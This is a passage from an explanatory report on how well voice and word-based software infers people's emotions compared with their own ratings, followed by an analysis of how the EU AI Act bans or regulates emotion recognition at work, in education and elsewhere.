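How well speech reveals a feeling also depends on whether the speaker is describing an emotional event or their reaction to it. Guo, Francoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition*, showed film clips to 97 students and asked them to describe aloud the scene that had moved them most and how it made them feel. A language model separated the descriptions of the film from the students' reactions. The descriptions better predicted the emotion the clip was meant to cause, and the reactions better predicted what the students said they felt. Models given only the sound did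 much worse than those given the words.

### When nobody asks about feelings

In *The Language of Well-Being*, a 2020 study of unprompted speech, 185 American students wore a small device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. They could not tell when it was recording. Four times a day they also reported their positive and negative emotions. The study collected 1,579 periods with both speech and ratings.

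The researchers compared each student's speech and feelings with that student's own average, which let them test whether a person's speech changes with their feelings. Koch and colleagues did not test this separately. Counts of emotion words were not significantly linked to what the students felt. In ordinary conversation, people order food and make plans, and a word such as "great" may describe an amount of homework.

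Listeners did better than word counts, so the recordings contained information about emotion that the counts missed. Research assistants heard about three minutes of sound from an hour and rated how the student seemed to feel. Their ratings tracked the student's positive emotion fairly well (a standardised coefficient of 0.37, which can be read much like a correlation) and negative emotion weakly (0.16). Students also felt more positive than usual when they spoke more (0.20).

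The listeners may have learned more from the conversation than from the student's tone. In *(Not) Hearing Happiness*, Weidman, Sun and colleagues (2020) used recordings from the same project in one of their three studies of everyday happiness. Acoustic features predicted happy mood barely better than chance, and human coders gave no further insight into it. The evidence that people can hear an ordinary good mood is therefore mixed.

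### Keeping the words the same

Researchers can isolate tone of voice by giving everyone the same words to say. In *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026) had 560 people in Germany read sentences aloud on their phones, usually in the evening. Some sentences were cheerful ("My team won yesterday"), some gloomy and some neutral. The phone calculated the acoustic features and immediately deleted the recording, so the researchers never received the recordings.

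From 9,877 recordings, the 88 standard features predicted self-rated arousal with a correlation of 0.12 and valence with a correlation of 0.02. A much larger set of 6,373 features raised these correlations only to 0.13 and 0.03. The same features identified the speaker's sex with about 92% accuracy, so the recordings did contain usable information about the speaker.

Reading aloud may have hidden feelings that would be audible in conversation. A person who would sigh while talking about a bad day may read "The plate is on the round table" in a neutral voice. The study shows that tone reveals little in this kind of reading, but tone may reveal more when people choose their own words. Without recordings, the researchers also couldn't check that people had read the sentences correctly.

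Differences between speakers also made the task harder. About two-thirds of the variation in loudness was between participants, perhaps because some people naturally speak loudly or hold the phone closer. A loud recording is therefore weak evidence of excitement unless the software compares it with how loud that person's recordings usually are.

### Comparing speakers with themselves

A person's voice may reveal more about their feelings when compared with how they usually sound. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for 51 Dutch speakers, who used an app to rate their feelings up to ten times a day for two weeks. The app also asked them to talk for about a minute about what they had done and how it made them feel.

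The 1,015 recordings showed weak but fairly consistent links between speech and feeling. People spoke more loudly and paused for less time when they felt happier or more activated, and they used more positive words when they felt happier. None of the significant correlations exceeded 0.25. Word use predicted about 10% of the variation in happiness, and adding acoustic features raised this only to 11%. Participants recorded themselves after only 19% of the surveys, so the results may not apply to moments when they were too busy or upset to talk.

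Li, Maddala and colleagues reported clearer links between voice and valence in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* (November 2026). The 289 American students in the study answered prompts about three times a week. Many of the prompts, such as "Describe a place you like to visit", did not ask about feelings. The students also chose emojis to show how they felt. On days when a student chose a negative emoji first, that student's voice tended to be lower and quieter than usual.

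The links were statistically strong but small. Students' first emoji was negative in about 48% of entries. If a student's pitch was one standard deviation higher than usual, the odds of a negative emoji were multiplied by 0.78, which would reduce a 48% chance to about 42%. Even this overstates how useful the voice is, because the researchers calculated the standard deviation across all the students' recordings. Voices differ so much between people that a single student's pitch would rarely change by that much.

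In the student study, no feature of the voice was linked to arousal, although studies usually find arousal easier to hear than valence. This may be a problem with the measure, because the students never rated their arousal. The researchers inferred it from the first emoji, counting "hopeful" as high activation and "confused" as low. They also matched recordings to emojis by day, so a student could record in the morning and choose the emoji that evening.

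The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the app, conclude that voice measures can be an effective tool for monitoring changes in feelings. The study supports a more modest conclusion, because it found that these measures differed on average between better and worse days but didn't test how often they would correctly identify a new student's bad day.

### Trained on listeners, tested on speakers

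El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether software trained on listeners' labels can also predict speakers' own ratings. They trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated, then tested them on 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each and on the acted dialogues in IEMOCAP. The table gives the CCCs for the model that used the sound. A CCC measures how closely the predictions match the ratings in value as well as in order.

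| Test material | What the model predicted | Match with observers | Match with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscripted monologues | Arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Unscripted monologues | Valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Acted dialogues | Arousal | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted dialogues | Valence | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The model predicted observers' ratings of arousal in the monologues fairly well, but its predictions were almost unrelated to how activated the speakers said they were. The observers' ratings didn't match the speakers' either (a CCC of −0.04), so even a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would not have predicted the speakers' own.

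The comparison for the monologues isn't exact, because observers rated short segments while speakers gave one rating for the whole monologue. But averaging the model's predictions over the segments didn't help, and the CCC for the speakers' own arousal ratings was still about zero.

Words were a better guide to valence. Two models that used the transcripts agreed much more with observers' ratings (CCCs of 0.62 and 0.64) than with speakers' ratings (just over 0.30). A language model without any special training scored slightly higher with speakers' ratings, at 0.34.

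Valence predictions were much better when a language model rated the subject as mattering to the speaker. For the most significant material, even models trained on listeners' labels reached CCCs of about 0.6 to 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings. The researchers checked a tenth of the significance ratings for obvious errors, but did not ask the speakers how much the subjects mattered to them.

Significance and valence were almost uncorrelated in the monologues (0.01), but speakers may still have had a wider range of feelings about significant subjects, which could explain some of the improvement.

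The benefit of adding speakers' own ratings to the training data depends on where those ratings come from. Further training the sound model on the actors' self-reports lowered its CCC for valence in the monologues from 0.26 to 0.04. The model had probably learned something about acted dialogue that did not apply to people speaking for themselves.

### A newer model that knows the speaker

Koch and colleagues used a 2019 language model for their text embeddings, so their 0.37 is not the limit for current software. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a system based on Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4.8. For two weeks, 19 people told it about events in their lives and rated their feelings on nine-point scales, which gave 1,093 sessions for comparison.

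The system's estimates of valence correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.68 and were off by 1.2 points on average. The correlation was lower for dominance, the feeling of being in control (0.54), and much lower for arousal (0.24). The system had no access to tone of voice, because participants typed four-fifths of their accounts and it received only transcripts of the spoken ones.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the newer model. A dictionary method reached a correlation of 0.32 on the same accounts, close to the 0.33 for word counts in Koch and colleagues' recordings. Claude reached 0.64 without the instructions for analysing the event.

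But the system also had help that software listening to a stranger would lack. Before the study, each participant gave an interview and rated their feelings about a sample event. The system kept notes from earlier sessions, including where its estimates differed from the participant's own ratings, so it could learn how each person used the scale. Participants also adapted to the system. One learned to state the strength of her feelings explicitly, and another softened her wording because the system read her emotions as "way too extreme".

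Participants never saw the system's estimates, and the accuracy of those estimates had little to do with how well they felt the system understood them. They valued questions that clarified the situation and replies that acknowledged their feelings. Customers' satisfaction with an "empathetic" voice agent is therefore not evidence that it identifies their emotions correctly.

### How good a standard is self-report?

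All these results depend on people's self-ratings, which also contain errors. Many of the studies asked only one question about each feeling, so one hasty tap could change the "correct" answer.

Random errors of this kind make software look less accurate than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that only 60% of the variation in contentment ratings reflected real differences in contentment. A perfect prediction of contentment would then correlate with the ratings at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and an observed correlation of 0.37 would correspond to a correlation of 0.37 / 0.77 ≈ 0.48 with actual contentment. Better questions could therefore raise the apparent accuracy of the same software.

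Other errors can make software seem more accurate than it is. A student who wants to seem cheerful may choose a high rating for contentment and then give a cheerful description of the day. The rating and the recording would match, and the software would get credit for predicting a feeling the student didn't have.

People may also understand a question differently from the researchers. Koch and colleagues asked about "energy" because they thought "aroused" might confuse people. In theory, contentment is a calm state, but students who reported more contentment also tended to report more energy (a correlation of 0.44). They may have taken "energy" to mean feeling lively and well, which is partly about valence. This may partly explain why arousal was nearly as predictable as contentment in that study.

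Asking people soon after an experience reduces memory errors. In the student voice study, the voice was linked to daily mood but not to weekly ratings of loneliness or acceptance by friends. The researchers suggest that one intense day can distort a rating of the whole week, although they also had far fewer weekly ratings to analyse. Carlier and colleagues warn that people who are questioned often may get bored and answer carelessly, and that repeatedly thinking about emotions may change those emotions.

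Despite these problems, the ratings carry some information. Listeners in the 2020 study could not see the students' self-ratings, yet they partly agreed with them about when the students felt better or worse than usual. But closer agreement with observers doesn't always mean a self-report is better. In El-Tawil and colleagues' data, the actors who rated themselves after watching their recordings agreed with observers far more than the people who rated themselves straight after speaking, on both valence and arousal (for arousal, a CCC of 0.56 against about zero).

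Researchers could separate the effect of watching oneself from the effect of acting by having the same people rate their feelings right after speaking and again after watching the recording.

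## How does the law treat machines that infer emotion?

The European Union regulates emotion recognition by name in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, and places duties on companies that make or use it in other settings. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people use their systems' results in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

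### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the pitch of their voice. In the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, the term covers only data that can identify a person. The AI Act's definition doesn't include that requirement, so the Act covers call-centre software that infers emotion from callers' voices even if it can't identify the callers.

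The EU AI Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a car that detects a drowsy driver falls outside its definition of emotion recognition. Merely detecting an obvious expression doesn't count either. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the standard example: detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is.

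The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give the example of a broadcaster that uses software to count how often its newsreaders smile. Counting smiles is not emotion recognition, but if the software also reported that the newsreaders were happy, it would be, and the ban would apply because they are at work. The draft treats detecting a raised voice the same way.

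This distinction fits the psychologists' objection that a smile or a scowl is weak evidence of a feeling. The law firm Bird & Bird suggests in *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that doubts about the science may be the reason for the distinction. But a manager who reads "raised voice: 14 times" on a dashboard can still conclude that the employee was angry.

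A supplier would probably fail if it argued that its software does not infer emotion because it predicts only how a voice sounds to listeners, which is mostly how Hume AI describes its software in its announcements. The definition gives this argument some support because it depends on the system's purpose, which the supplier states. But under the draft guidelines, software that finds that someone is showing an "angry attitude" counts as emotion recognition, whatever the supplier calls it, and "sounds frustrated" is hard to tell apart from "shows a frustrated attitude".

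### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. It makes an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

The reasons for the ban are in Recital 44, part of the Act's introductory text. The scientific reason is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person varies, so the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalise poorly. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set out for inferring emotion from faces. The other reasons are that the systems are intrusive and that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, which could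 lead to unfair treatment.

The scientific reasons for the ban can't explain why it stops at work and education, since a sharp tone is no better evidence of anger in a customer than in an employee. The difference in power is a better explanation, because a customer can often take their business elsewhere, while an employee whom the software labels hostile may lose a promotion. More accurate software would therefore not remove the case for the ban, and an employer that could reliably detect hidden anger would intrude further on its employees.

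The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban is narrower than the Act's definition of emotion recognition. For example, the definition includes inferring intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Software that predicted from an employee's voice that she meant to resign might therefore fall outside the ban.

The ban's wording is wider in another respect, because it doesn't mention biometric data. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission nevertheless interprets the ban as limited to such data in its February 2025 guidelines on banned practices. The guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment and probation periods. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so the ban could be broader than the Commission thinks.

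The medical and safety exception is also open to dispute. The recital gives therapeutic use as an example. When the Dutch data protection authority consulted the public on how to apply the ban, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, urged it to allow no exceptions or to interpret them narrowly, according to Biometric Update's *EPIC*. EPIC argued in its submission that people often express emotions they don't feel, for instance by looking calm to avoid a conflict. That is a good reason to distrust a system that claims to detect hidden distress, but a weaker objection to a therapist using the software to prompt a question that the patient can then answer.

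### Duties on other uses

Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is generally "high-risk", a legal category for systems that companies may sell and use if they meet certain requirements. Suppliers must, among other things, manage risks, use training data of suitable quality, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the timetable is:

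| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties for breaking the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to the software | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The date for penalties comes from Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

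Other systems put on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers can sell new copies of these systems after that date. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline, but voice software may not stay exempt for long if developers keep retraining it, depending on which updates count as significant.

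Some emotion recognition systems may also qualify for an exemption. The draft guidelines describe one for high-risk systems that pose little danger, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Suppliers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the system. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, which probably rules out most software that scores callers' emotions. The European Commission's July guidelines don't mention the exemption in their discussion of emotion recognition, and describe every system outside the ban as high-risk.

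The high-risk rules are meant to ensure that systems perform accurately, but the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If a supplier states that its software is meant to predict the emotion listeners hear, it might only have to test the software against listeners' labels, without ever asking callers what they felt.

The company that uses the software, not its supplier, already has a duty to inform people. A call centre must tell callers, in speech or writing, that it uses emotion recognition by the time it first analyses their voices. The Act doesn't require it to explain why it uses the software, though data protection law may. "We may record this call for training purposes" would presumably not be enough, because it doesn't mention emotion recognition. The duty also covers software that analyses recordings afterwards. It does not apply where the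 law permits the police to use such systems to detect or investigate crimes.

Informing people does not make an unlawful use lawful. An employer can't avoid the ban by putting up a notice in the office.

### How the rules apply in practice

The European Commission's guidance relies heavily on examples. The table lists examples from the draft guidelines, the Commission's *Biometrics* page, and law firms' and news outlets' accounts of the 2025 guidelines on the ban.

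| Use | What the software analyses | Legal status, by the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Voice | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Voice | High-risk |
| A company monitors the mood of a team in video meetings | Voice and images | Banned |
| An employer infers emotions from how staff type | Keystrokes | Banned |
| A program describes the tone of an article | Typed text | Not emotion recognition under the Act |
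| A watch tells its wearer what mood they are in | Voice and heart rate | High-risk |
| A concert venue looks for aggression in the crowd | Voices, faces and movements | High-risk |

The difference between the first two rows is hard to maintain in practice. According to Bird & Bird's *New EU AI Act guidelines*, a call centre may track its customers' emotions only if it doesn't track its employees' at the same time. Both people speak on every call, so if the recording mixes their voices, the software has to separate them reliably, or it will sometimes label the employee's anger as the customer's.

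A call centre could also use customers' emotions to judge its staff, for instance by ranking employees by how often callers end a conversation angry. The software would infer nothing about the employees' feelings, so the ban might not apply. The software's mistakes would still harm the employees. The Act's separate high-risk rules for software that manages workers may cover such a ranking.

### Is biometric data the right place to draw the line?

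Suppose Maya sends "Fine. Do whatever you want" to her manager in a work chat, and her employer's software labels it "anger". Under the Commission's reading, the ban would not apply if the software used only her words, but it would apply if the software used her typing rhythm, or her voice had she said the words in a meeting.

One argument for this line is that people have more control over their words than over their voices. Maya can reread her message and delete it, but she can't easily remove the tension from her voice. The line also keeps the ban to a manageable size. Office workers use language models to summarise complaints and soften blunt emails, which often involves judging the emotion in a text. A ban on all such inferences at work would cover a program that warns Maya that her own draft sounds angry.

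The main argument against treating voice and text differently is that an employer has the same power over Maya whether it analyses her voice or her messages. Software can also misread her either way, since the emotions that strangers and language models assign to posts often differ from those the writers report. In studies that compared the two, words usually revealed more about people's feelings than tone of voice did, so if the ban is meant to stop employers from finding out what their staff feel, it leaves out the more informative source. The distinction makes more sense if the aim is to stop employers from acting on especially weak evidence.

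Other laws fill only part of the gap. The GDPR applies to Maya's messages because they are personal data, but *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann, Sears and colleagues, 2023) points out that the regulation doesn't explicitly include emotion data among the special categories that get extra protection. Some messages may still qualify, for example if they reveal an illness.

A better rule might depend on how the employer uses the result. A ban on scoring individual employees' emotions, from any kind of data, would address the difference in power and still allow a program that helps Maya rewrite her email. Such a ban would be harder to enforce, because an employer could use the same general-purpose language model for both tasks.

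### Systems that use both words and voice

Many products analyse a transcript and the sound together. If the sound contributes to the emotion label, the system still infers emotion from biometric data. A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work between two programs, because the European Commission's draft treats programs that jointly influence a decision about someone as a single system.

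The answer is less clear if one program transcribes a call and deletes the recording, and another labels the emotions in the transcript. The second program processes only text, which suggests that the system falls outside the definition. But the draft's example of text analysis is a program that describes the tone of an article, which is quite different from scoring an employee's phone calls. A regulator could also point out that the two programs together turn a voice into an emotion label. The company's position would be weaker still if the transcript recorded pauses or shouting, since these describe how the person spoke.

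The draft doesn't class text-based AI companions, chatbots designed to be a friend or partner, as high-risk in themselves. But a companion may become high-risk if it infers emotions from a user's voice or face during a call.

Audio language models make the line between speech and text look more arbitrary, because they take in the whole recording but may rely mostly on the words. Such a model could give Maya's spoken reply the same label as a text model would, based on the same words. An employer that used the audio model would break the ban, while one that used the text model on her typed message would not.
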